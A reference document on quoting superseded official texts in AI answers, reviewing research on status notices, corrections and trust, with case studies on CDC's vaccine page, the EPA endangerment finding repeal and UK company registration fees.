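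### When the copy is exact and the rule has lapsed

Some answers contain evidence that they are out of date. In the EBU study, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot in late May 2025 who the pope was. Copilot named Francis, although Leo XIV had already succeeded him, and also stated that Francis had died on 21 April. This was a factual error, not a misquotation, but an exact quotation could have produced it just as easily, because a page from 2024 that called Francis the current pope would pass all five steps of the check.

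A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does. Anichkov and colleagues publish one for each clause of the codes they used, along with the rule for normalising the text first. If a reader's copy produces a different hash, its text is different. A hash is therefore a good way to confirm which version a quotation came from, but, like a signature on a file, it can't show whether that version still applies.

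Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully supported claim may rest on an outdated source. One of their four guidelines, on preventing heart disease, dates from 2019, while those on blood pressure and cholesterol are from 2025 and 2026. If a newer guideline has changed a piece of advice in the 2019 one, a model that quotes the old advice exactly can still get full marks for exactness and support. To catch this, the system has to check whether that particular recommendation is still current.

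## What readers do with a notice that a text is out of date

An answer can quote the council's 2023 fee list exactly, put a correct notice beside it, and still leave a trader believing a permit costs £30. The notice works only if the trader sees it, understands it, believes it and stops relying on the old fee. The remedy depends on which step fails, since bolder type won't help someone who read the notice and misunderstood it.

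No study seems to have tested notices that a quotation in an AI answer is out of date. The closest evidence comes from experiments on disinformation warnings, labels on unreviewed research, corrections to news stories and general disclaimers on AI text. Much of it concerns claims that were never true, whereas superseded text was once correct, as the £30 fee was for 22 months.

### Seeing the notice

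The UK's business department abandoned "withdrawn" banners partly because participants in its user research skipped them. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) saw much the same behaviour when they watched 40 students look up facts on Google, such as the party of Taiwan's premier. The students could use either of two websites for each fact, and in two of the four rounds the researchers attached a disinformation warning to the first site. Half the students saw a line of bold text and a red icon next to the search result. The others saw a red full-screen page after clicking the result and needed two more clicks to get past it.

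| | Warning beside the result | Full-screen warning |
|---|---|---|
| Went on to the flagged site | 33 of 40 times | 18 of 40 times |
| Visited the other site | 11 of 40 times | 23 of 40 times |
| Students who noticed the warning | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Students who understood that it was about disinformation | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Of the 16 students who noticed the smaller warning, nine saw the icon but not the words. The full-screen page did better, but not always because students understood it. Seven took it for a warning about a virus or some other danger and went back without reading it. In a follow-up with 238 online workers and eight full-screen designs, the warnings again changed what people did, but how well people understood them made no clear difference. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that some people found it easier to pick another search result than to deal with the warning.

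A status notice would work poorly if it frightened readers away from the old text. Someone who avoids the 2023 fee list hasn't learned that the fee is now £45, and a trader disputing a 2024 charge needs to read the old list.

People also heed a warning less after seeing it repeatedly. In one experiment, 102 students saw permission warnings in a mock app store every weekday for three weeks. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for something risky, such as permission to delete photos. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same and 76% among those whose warning kept changing its appearance. Printing the same notice under every old quotation probably carries the same risk.

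Evidence on where to put a disclaimer is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged only from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. But the 3.12 average was for paragraphs with no disclaimer, so it's doubtful that the ratings measured the influence of disclaimers.

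### Understanding the notice

Readers often need to know how an institution works to understand a status label. The best-studied example is "preprint", which means a research paper posted online before other experts have reviewed it. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) gave people five research findings, described either as preprints or as peer-reviewed articles, and asked them to rate each finding's credibility from 1 to 7.

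The table gives the drop in credibility for preprints as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What readers learned about the preprints | Sample | Drop in credibility (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they were preprints | 204, Germany | 0.18, not significant |
| Only that they were preprints | 466, US | 0.14, not significant |
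| A full paragraph on peer review and preprints | 113, Germany | 0.70 |
| That preprints are not peer reviewed | 727, US (shared by these three rows) | 0.21 |
| The same, with a three-sentence explanation from the papers' authors | | 0.25 |
| The same, with that explanation from no named source | | 0.33 |

A bare label had little effect, but adding an explanation helped. It is less clear how much explanation people need, because the last three versions didn't differ significantly. The 0.70 figure comes from a small group of students, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 1.09. Even the best of the short versions lowered the average rating only from 4.65 to 4.31.

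These results also come from careful readers. In the last study, Wingen and colleagues recruited 1,051 people and kept only the 739 who passed a check on whether they had understood the text. People who skim an AI answer might not pass such a check, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

Few people could say what "preprint" meant. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,702 definitions from American students and members of the general public who had just read a news story about a preprint. About 28% of the students defined the word accurately, compared with 10% of the general public. One reader thought it meant "easier for the reader to understand". Some of the stories explained that the study was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed, which helped the students but not the general public.

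Officials use the words "withdrawn", "superseded" and "archived" every day, but readers may well misunderstand them. Archives themselves don't use "archived" to mean that a text is out of date. Readers need much less background knowledge to understand a notice that gives an end date and a new price.

### Believing it and letting go of the old text

Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who they think issued it. Eight of the 40 students in the search experiment said they would be more likely to heed a warning if they knew it came from Google. One student concluded that Princeton University had flagged the site and clicked past the full-screen warning, because they didn't think a university was a credible judge of disinformation. Seven distrusted such warnings after earlier false alarms. If an AI system wrongly marks current rules as lapsed, people will therefore probably ignore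 its correct notices too.

*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* also examined the source of a challenge. In its first study, 96 Americans imagined sharing a striking finding from a prestigious journal and then coming across a report that contradicted it. The scenarios varied whether the report appeared in the same journal or a low-ranked one, and whether the original authors acknowledged it. The title states the paper's conclusion, but responses to an imagined contradiction are only a rough guide to how people treat a real retraction.

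People can also accept that a claim has been retracted and still believe it. Participants in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* read roughly a page and a half about a study and two firefighters, which suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters. The researchers then told them that the study and the firefighters were invented. Earlier experiments had shown that opinions on this subject tend to survive even a retraction this complete. Training people to recognise the bias worked as a remedy, and so did "counter-speech", which argues against the retracted claim.

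Psychologists have studied a closely related problem, the continued influence effect, since the 1980s. In the usual experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws that explanation. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people often still draw on the liquids in their answers. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual result, which is that a correction reduces reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read about that cause. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect occurs even in people who can be shown to remember the correction, and even after a warning that misinformation tends to persist.

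Readers refer to a corrected detail less often when they also receive an alternative explanation. In one experiment from *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, people who received one referred to the detail 0.72 times on average, against 1.29 times for people who did not. Naming the false claim directly in the correction brought the average down to 0.56 and had a larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.17, against 0.07 for the alternative explanation).

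Most superseded texts have a replacement, so a notice that an old fee has ended can usually include the new one. It is harder when lawmakers repeal a rule without replacing it, because readers have no new rule to use in place of the old one.

Corrections also lose effect over time. In an experiment reported in *You don’t have to tell a story!*, scores on a memory test fell from 81% straight after reading to 62% after a delay, and the corrections had less effect by then too. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found lasting effects for negative misinformation but not for positive. The corrections worked about equally well on both, but the negative claims had shifted attitudes further to begin with. A safety warning that a regulator has since withdrawn might therefore influence readers for longer than a withdrawn recommendation.

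### Before the text or after it

"True" and "false" tags on headlines work best when people see them after reading the headline. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed people the tags before, during or after reading each headline, and asked them a week later how accurate the headlines were. People who saw the tags after reading were better at telling true headlines from false ones than the other groups. According to MIT News, the experiments involved 2,683 people, 18 true headlines and 18 false ones.

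The experiment does not justify putting a status notice at the bottom of an answer. It measured what people remembered after a week, whereas a trader may pay the fee within minutes. The researchers also controlled the task in which the tags appeared, while someone reading an AI answer can stop as soon as they see the fee and miss a notice that comes last.

The order of the parts within a correction may matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compared putting the myth first, putting the fact first and giving the fact alone in four experiments, and found that the choice of format played only a limited role.

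Another option is to prepare readers generally through "inoculation", which means warning people about misleading information, and often explaining how it misleads, before they see it. *Vaccination against misinformation* compared people with and without this preparation across several corrected stories, and its subtitle reports that inoculation reduced continued influence. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the effect survives a prior warning, because a technique can reduce an effect without removing it. Inoculation also seems impractical for a fee enquiry, which would have to start with a lesson on outdated web pages.

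### When the old text used to be right

These experiments apply well to papers retracted for bad data. A notice that a fee has lapsed is different, and in some ways easier to accept. The trader doesn't have to believe that the council was wrong, only that prices went up, as people expect them to. Few people are as attached to a permit fee as they are to a political opinion, and Kaiser and colleagues expected their warnings to be weaker where politics was involved.

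In other ways the trader's task is harder. The trader may remember paying the £30 in person, and that memory is stronger than the memory of one sentence in a story about a fire. The trader may also need to remember both fees, £30 for a dispute about 2024 and £45 for this year's permit. In continued-influence experiments, any use of the information that was corrected counts as a failure, so the trader's use of the old fee in the dispute would count as one even though it is correct. A notice that made people forget or reject the old text would score well in such an experiment but hinder the trader in the dispute.

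It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a notice works better when it names the old claim and supplies the new one, and that its effect will fade, but not that the effect will be the same size as in these studies.

### What a notice does to the text around it

Labelling some items can change how people read the rest. Kaiser and colleagues describe an experiment by Pennycook and others in which fact-check warnings on some headlines made people rate the unmarked headlines as more accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. If an AI answer cites three council documents and marks one as out of date, readers could likewise assume the other two have been checked, even if the system has no status record for either. Lawyers run into the same problem when a citator shows no flag. Readers will infer more from a missing notice as a system becomes better known for providing them.

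A broad warning carries the opposite risk, because it may also lower trust in accurate text. The nearest evidence is a survey of 2,000 UK adults, BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025). Everyone saw an AI news summary containing a real error, and half also saw a note saying that journalists had checked the summary and found errors of that type. Learning about such errors added 11 percentage points to the share of people whose instinct was to reject the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me". Some distrust of the summaries was justified, but the statement covered AI summaries in general, so a warning about one summary had also reduced trust in others, including accurate ones.

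A third worry concerns people who had never heard of the old rule. Familiar claims tend to seem truer, and a correction has to repeat the claim it corrects. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* explains how a correction could therefore make a false claim more familiar to people who first meet it there. This is a theoretical reason to leave the old £30 fee out of the answer when a new trader asks only what a permit costs today.

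### Labels that give only the age

News organisations have tried a simpler notice that states the age of the text. The Guardian used to put its age warning under the time stamp at the side of an article, but in 2019 it moved the warning above the headline (Tobitt, 2019, *Guardian adds more-obvious warnings to old stories*). It also began adding the year of publication to the picture that appears when someone shares an article more than 12 months old, according to BBC News' *Guardian to flag old news on social media*. This shows the year to people who see the shared post but never open the article.

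The Guardian had good reason to try such a notice. In Nieman Lab's *The Guardian's nifty old-article trick*, the Guardian's Chris Moran described a sudden rise in visits from Facebook almost every February to a six-year-old story about horsemeat. The story was accurate and was misleading only because the date was missing, so it resembles an old fee list more closely than most misinformation does.

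In June 2020 Facebook started showing a notification screen to anyone about to share a news article more than 90 days old (Facebook, *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share*, 2020). People could still share the article. *Facebook tackles a persistent problem* (Abril, 2020) quoted a Facebook vice president, John Hegeman, on internal research showing that an article's timeliness helps people decide "what to read, trust, and share". This research gave Facebook a reason to build the prompt but did not test it. Neither the Guardian nor Facebook seems to have published results from a controlled test, so it is unknown whether their labels changed what people believed or shared.

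A text's age is also a poor guide to whether it is out of date. A 90-day rule would have flagged the UK's old £40 registration fee for years while it was still correct. Facebook later added a notification for links about Covid-19 but exempted posts from government health authorities and bodies such as the World Health Organization, so as not to slow the spread of credible information. The exemption makes sense for judging credibility, but it doesn't help readers spot official advice that the same authority has since replaced.

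### Citations, disclaimers and trust in AI answers

An exact quotation from an old fee list has most of what people look for when deciding whether to believe an answer. BBC and Ipsos report that audiences scan AI responses for dates, figures and named sources, and that text containing them feels "credible, current, and safe to accept". In their survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question an AI summary.

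A link can make this worse. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a live question-answering experiment in which each answer came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised people's trust in the answers, even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they already had doubts. A link to the 2023 fee list is relevant, so it should reassure readers at least as much as a random one, and opening it would only confirm the old price.

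The effect of quotation marks themselves is less clear. BBC and Ipsos list verbatim quotes among the things that help readers orient themselves, but that conclusion comes from workshops with 36 people, not from a measurement of the effect.

Expressing uncertainty doesn't reliably make people more careful. All but one version of Todkar's paragraphs about AI carried the disclaimer that they "may be inaccurate or incomplete", and trust in them still averaged 3.84 out of 5. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A few comments like this can't show how common the reaction is, but they are a reason to doubt that "this may be out of date" would warn readers as well as "this fee ended on 1 February 2025".

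More specific warnings don't always change behaviour either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study of 669 people who wrote about their political opinions and then edited an AI version of the text. Some of them saw a pop-up, which they had to acknowledge twice, warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. Those writers still endorsed the AI version as a fair reflection of their views. They may have noticed the distortion and accepted it in return for clearer prose, whereas a reader who pays the wrong fee because a source is out of date gets no comparable benefit.

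In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that passed each answer to a second AI model and added a small marker below it. If the model had found a problem, the user could click the marker to read an explanation and see the relevant words highlighted. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots. The extension's 14 categories of problem include overconfidence and possible hallucination but not outdated information, so a correctly quoted old rule could easily pass without a warning.

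Most of these studies measure trust, which is only half of what matters here. A good notice should lower reliance on the old price without lowering reliance on the new one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has a more suitable design. Participants judge whether each AI answer is correct and, depending on their group, can consult the source document, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation. About 30% of the answers are wrong, and the researchers record accuracy, speed and confidence. The same method would work with a mix of current and outdated quotations.

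When an AI misuses an organisation's words, people may also blame the organisation or trust it less. According to the foreword to the EBU and BBC study of AI assistants, 42% of adults would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. In the BBC and Ipsos report, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Both figures measure what people say about news outlets rather than what they do. Councils differ from news outlets because a trader who stops trusting a council's fee list still has to pay the fee.

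## When the newer official text is disputed or less accurate

A text is superseded when a body entitled to replace or cancel it does so, but it can lose its official status without becoming any less accurate. A council sets permit fees, so its current fee list can hardly be wrong about them. A health agency has no power over what vaccines do, so its current page on vaccines can be wrong.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate or misleading |
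|---|---|---|
| Still stands | Companies House's 2026 fee list, with paper registration at £124 | The current page on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Replaced or withdrawn | The earlier CDC page, which reported no link | *The Lancet*'s retracted 1998 MMR paper |

A system that always prefers the current official text will get the fee right and leave out the *Lancet* paper, but it will give the worse answer on vaccines and autism.

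### CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The 30 December 2024 version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated that "studies have shown that there is no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism. A disability organisation's website has a printout of it from August 2025. The printout shows CDC's name, the web address and the date, but not that the text has since changed, so a reader who finds it through a search could easily take it as current.

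The fact-check *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) dates the replacement to 19 November 2025. Under the same title, CDC now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", saying research has "not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The page cites the Data Quality Act, which sets standards for the information that federal agencies publish. Axios (2025) reported that a health department spokesman said the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". According to a local website's *Vaccines Don't Cause Autism*, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, said he had personally told CDC to abandon its old position.

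Medical bodies rejected the new text. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said there was no link between vaccines and autism. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* cites as evidence 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people.

The new page has one fair point. It quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old "no link" statement was broader than that finding. But a gap in the research on some vaccines is not evidence of harm, and no number of studies can rule out every possibility. The page also states that reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the MMR vaccine.

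New findings don't seem to explain the change. The four reviews in the page's timeline date from 1991 to 2021, so they all predate CDC's 2024 text. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's research programme had not produced evidence of a link as of August 2026.

Even the current page is hard to quote accurately, because it still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. During his confirmation, Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy to keep such language on the site. In a footnote on an April 2026 copy of the page, CDC explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that CDC changed the footnote in July as a gesture to Cassidy, who then backed the nominee to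 lead the agency. The new footnote reads "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism", with no explanation of why the heading contradicts the text below it. A system could therefore copy the heading exactly from the live page and misstate CDC's position, even though the heading is right about vaccines.

The July revision also left in a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine and autism, which its publisher had retracted in May. A statistical reviewer had found "fundamental methodological flaws" in it. A September copy of the page still describes the study as meeting "criteria for reliability", though it adds that a 2014 review considered the evidence insufficient. This is the page's easiest fault to demonstrate, because anyone can look up the retraction, whatever they think of Kennedy.

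### The endangerment finding and its repeal

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act and directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to determine whether they threaten human health, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* EPA responded with its 2009 endangerment finding, in which it concluded that vehicle emissions contribute to a climate problem "reasonably anticipated to endanger public health and welfare", in the wording of the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). Once EPA makes such a finding, the Act requires it to regulate the pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*.

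EPA announced the repeal on 12 February 2026. National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) gives the effective date as 20 April. In the final rule, EPA concludes that it "lacks statutory authority" to regulate greenhouse gases in response to climate change under section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which covers new motor vehicles.

EPA's final rule gave narrower reasons for the repeal than its proposal had. In July 2025, EPA had also called the science "materially weaker than previously believed", according to ESG Today's *Trump Repeals Landmark “Endangerment Finding” Underlying Major Climate Regulations*. e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* describes how the final rule left out a disputed Energy Department report on the climate. EPA also did not finalise its additional grounds for repeal. An answer that EPA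 "no longer considers greenhouse gases harmful" would therefore misreport the rule.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that EPA still relies on challenges to climate science but presents them as statutory arguments. The objection has some force, since one of EPA's grounds is that vehicle standards make no material difference to the health and welfare concerns of 2009. That is partly a claim about the climate, though it concerns how much the standards achieve rather than whether warming does harm.

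A status notice also has to state the scope of a repeal correctly. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* says the repeal leaves in place greenhouse gas limits on stationary sources such as power plants. EPA's own web page, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), isn't a reliable guide to the repeal's status because, as last updated on 9 April, it announces a final rule at the top but describes the earlier standards lower down as "proposed to be superseded".

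Courts have not yet decided whether the repeal is lawful. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the 2009 finding in 2012, relying partly on *Chevron* deference, the law firm Davis Polk notes. That ruling still stood after *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, but EPA now cites *Loper Bright* to argue that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power it used.

According to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), the first challenge to the repeal reached the same court on 18 February, and challengers later asked the judges to suspend the repeal during the case. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) reported that in mid-August the court had still not decided the procedural motions or set a timetable for the main arguments. Both blogs strongly support the repeal, so they are useful here only for events in the case.

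The repeal was therefore in force in August, though its legality had not been settled. A car manufacturer needs to know this when asking what it has to report, but a student can't learn whether greenhouse gases endanger health from a ruling on the limits of EPA's powers.

### A vaccine schedule blocked by a court

On 5 January 2026, CDC cut the number of vaccinations it routinely recommends for children. District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the cut on 16 March, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy also set aside votes by CDC's vaccine advisers, including one to downgrade the recommendation of hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from the advisory panel.

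The January schedule doesn't quite fit any of the usual ways a text stops applying. CDC issued it and hasn't withdrawn it, but the court order keeps it from applying. A system that simply picked the latest version would therefore have chosen the wrong text.

It would also be wrong to call the January schedule "suspended pending appeal". The government's appeal covers only the 13 appointments, so the schedule will remain blocked even if the government wins. The appeals court heard arguments on 6 October, and the chief judge questioned whether Murphy had justified the appointments part of the order. Someone who saw only a headline about the appeal could easily expect the January schedule to return.

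On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, in response to what Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* calls a legal setback. A week later the administration was still working to implement it, Seitz and Armour reported. In September a federal judge in California let a group of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. A status record for the schedule needs a separate entry for each of these events, and if a court later lifts the block, the restored rule needs its own start date.

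Murphy's order doesn't settle the medical question. In the part about the panel, the judge found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. But how a panel was chosen doesn't determine whether its advice is sound. An answer about whether a child should have a particular vaccine therefore needs medical evidence as well as the state of the litigation.

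### Following the official text or the evidence

One position is that an AI system should follow whatever the responsible body now says. A company that builds a chatbot has no mandate to overrule a government agency and isn't accountable to voters. The rule is also predictable, because it treats every administration the same way, and users can check the result against the agency's site. It's plainly the right rule for fees, permits and reporting duties, because the official text creates the obligation.

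The rule of following the newest official text fails when that text makes a claim about nature. Under this rule, a system that told parents on 18 November 2025 that vaccines don't cause autism would have had to tell them two days later that this claim lacked evidence, though no new study had shown a link. Following the official text also isn't politically neutral if a political appointee ordered the change.

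The rival position is to follow the weight of evidence. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants to know about vaccines rather than CDC's website, and a wrong answer may affect a child's health. Large studies from several countries are a better basis for that answer than a page that one government can quickly rewrite. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that former CDC officials have said the agency's material on vaccine safety can no longer be trusted.

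Letting a model overrule an official body requires someone to decide that the body is wrong. If the developer keeps a list of trusted organisations, choosing them is a political act. The American Academy of Pediatrics, for instance, is a serious scientific source on childhood vaccines, but it is also suing the government over them. If the model decides for itself, it may reject a sound update, such as the narrowing of advice on beta-blockers after heart attacks, because it has read the old advice more often and mistakes that familiarity for stronger evidence.

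The third position is to report a text's official status and the evidence for its claims separately, each with its own source. Readers can then learn that CDC changed its page and that large studies have found no link, and can check either statement without accepting the other. This also works for the endangerment finding, where the legal and scientific questions have different answers. Writers still need judgment, because presenting CDC's page and the Academy's reply as equal opinions would misrepresent the research, and adding a note on evidence to every official text would make the important notes easy to miss.

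Separate reporting still seems the best of the three approaches, as long as the order depends on the question. For "Do vaccines cause autism?" the answer should start with the evidence and then mention CDC's change. For "What does CDC say now?" it should start with the current wording and then describe the change. If a car manufacturer asks about its duties, the answer should give the rule in force and the pending case, without a long discussion of climate science.

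Developers can reduce the political risk by deciding in advance what triggers a note on evidence. Suitable triggers include the retraction of a study that the official text relies on, or a systematic review that contradicts the text. The 2010 hepatitis B study meets the first test regardless of who runs the health department. The same triggers have to apply to texts from every government, and a developer can test this by changing the party names in a set of examples and comparing the notices. Subject experts will still have to decide which reviews are good enough, and they will sometimes disagree.

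### "Outdated", "corrected" and "replaced"

A single word in a status notice can take a side. These are four ways to introduce CDC's 2024 statement.

| Wording | What a reader may infer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "CDC's outdated statement" | Research has moved on | No new study had shown a link |
| "CDC has corrected its statement" | The old text was wrong | It adopts CDC's own description of the change |
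| "CDC's misleading new page" | The new text is wrong | It's a judgment that needs evidence or a named source |
| "CDC replaced this statement on 19 November 2025" | CDC changed its text, perhaps because it had learned something | It leaves out the evidence |

Calling a scientific statement "outdated" suggests that later work has shown it to be wrong, though the word is harmless for a fee. "Replaced on [date] by [body]" reports only the event, so people who disagree about vaccines can agree that it's true. The same wording would suit the endangerment finding now, and its repeal if a court struck that down.

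The neutral wording can still mislead. Readers normally expect a health agency to change a scientific statement for scientific reasons, so if the notice gives only the date of the change, they may assume new research prompted it. On a question of fact, the notice therefore also needs a sentence about the evidence. Including CDC's stated reason helps too, as long as the answer attributes it to CDC.

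A publisher may also judge the new text openly. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* (2025) begins with an editorial note that quotes the new CDC text and calls its claims "misleading". The label shows whose opinion this is, and the article then cites other authorities. The note gets the date of the change slightly wrong, giving "Wednesday, November 18" when that Wednesday was the 19th. Readers can catch that error with a calendar, but they would have to read the research to check whether the claims are misleading.

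## Writing and testing an answer that quotes a superseded source

After a system has found the right version, copied it exactly and chosen neutral wording, it still has to fit all this into an answer that people will read. The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of the practices of citators, archives and journals and of tests of AI systems.

1. Identify the date the question is about. "What does it cost?" is about today, while "Did I pay the right fee in 2022?" is about 2022. If the wording leaves the date open, answer for today and state the date.
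2. Decide whether the reader needs the old words. Someone who asks what a page used to say does, and so does someone who has an old copy or is arguing about past conduct. Someone who only wants today's price doesn't.
3. Look up the status of every passage the answer will quote, including those that look current. The record should cover that sentence or figure as well as the whole document.
4. Have software copy the words from the stored version.
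5. Attribute them to that version, with its date and a verb in the past tense ("the 2023 list gave the fee as").
6. Put the status notice in the sentence next to the quotation.
7. Name what replaced the old text, and when.
8. Quote the current text, with its own source.
9. State anything the system could not confirm, as specifically as possible. "The copy has no date" is more useful than "this may be out of date".

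The nine steps are in the order of the work, but the answer itself often starts with the current rule, and most answers need only some of the steps. Computer Weekly reported that the chatbots in the Open Data Institute's test buried key facts in long replies. An answer that went through all nine steps to give a simple price would bury the price too.

### The registration fee

Suppose someone planning a charity wants to register it as a company and asks, "What does it cost?" A finished answer could read:

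> Registering a charitable company with Companies House costs £100 online or £124 by post. The government's page *Register your company* gives the online price: "It costs £100 and can be paid by debit or credit card." If you don't want "limited" in the company's name, you have to register by post. A charitable incorporated organisation registers with the Charity Commission instead and doesn't pay this fee.

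Everything quoted here is current, so the answer doesn't need a notice or any mention of the old £40 fee. The detail about "limited" is easy to overlook, but a charity that wants to drop the word pays £24 more.

A bad answer would be "An older GOV.UK guide put the fee at £40, but prices may have changed, so please check the official website." All of that is true, but the only price it gives is no longer correct, and the reader has to look up the current one.

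If the same person asks, "What did the old page say about registering by post?", the old words are the point of the question:

> An older copy of the government's guide *Set up a charity* gave the price of registering a charitable company by post: "It costs £40." The fee rose to £71 on 1 May 2024 and has been £124 since 1 February 2026. The copy is undated, so it's unclear when the government published it. The current guide gives no price.

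The system needs more than one source for this history. The official list, *Changes to Companies House Fees*, now has a column for new fees but none for old ones. *Companies House fees have increased from 1 February* (2026), a news item from the accountancy firm 10 Chartered Accountants, gives both the old £71 fee and the new one.

The answer "The old GOV.UK guide gave the price as £40 by post and £13 online" would be misattributed, because the old copy contains the £40 figure but no online price. The £13 comes from the AI overview that Di Tunno and Starr describe, and they don't name the page behind it.

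### One sentence from Chevron

Someone whose lecture notes quote *Chevron* asks whether courts have to accept a government agency's reading of an unclear statute.

> Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled that duty in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron* (1984), if a statute was "silent or ambiguous with respect to the specific issue", courts had to decide "whether the agency's answer is based on a permissible construction of the statute". Judges must now use "independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority". *Chevron*'s ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of "stationary source" was lawful is still precedent.

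The notice names the one rule the Court overruled, the date, the later case and the part of *Chevron* that survives. A bad answer would be "The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now ignore agencies' views and the EPA's definition is no longer lawful." Both conclusions overstate what the Court overruled. In *Loper Bright* the Court said that an agency's view may still help a judge, and that judges must respect any discretion a statute validly gives to an agency. It also left the ruling on the EPA's definition in place.

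The quotation comes from page 843 of the official report of *Chevron*, but its second half also appears in the syllabus, a summary at the front that is not part of the Supreme Court's opinion. A program that searches for those words will find the syllabus first and may cite the wrong page. In one scanned copy, the footnote number after "statute" also appears as a quotation mark.

### Unknown status and partial changes

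*Set up a limited company*, a page on Northern Ireland's official business advice site, gives the price of registration as £12 online and £40 by post. Its text includes no date or status notice. A system with no status record for the page can still establish that both prices are wrong. Its answer should correct the price without calling the page "withdrawn", which would be a guess: "This page gives the online fee as £12. Companies House has charged £100 since 1 February 2026. It's unclear whether anyone still maintains the page."

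The GOV.UK page for the factsheet *Starting a limited company* (2012) marks it as withdrawn but names no replacement. In the page's extracted text, no date follows the words "This publication was withdrawn on", and the next line gives 29 September 2016 as the day the factsheet was "originally archived". A model could easily give that date as the withdrawal date. A safer notice would be "GOV.UK has withdrawn this factsheet and names no replacement. It had archived the factsheet by September 2016."

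If a system can't establish either the status of a text or the current rule, it should give the date of the text and the date of the last check, as legislation.gov.uk does. A copy of Part 4 of the *Charities Act 2011* generated in July 2024 shows the text as it stood on 27 June 2018. Its header also includes the date of the last check for changes, 12 July 2024, and a warning about "changes that may be brought into force at a future date". A reader could easily mistake the 2024 date for the date of the wording, so an answer should explain what each date means.

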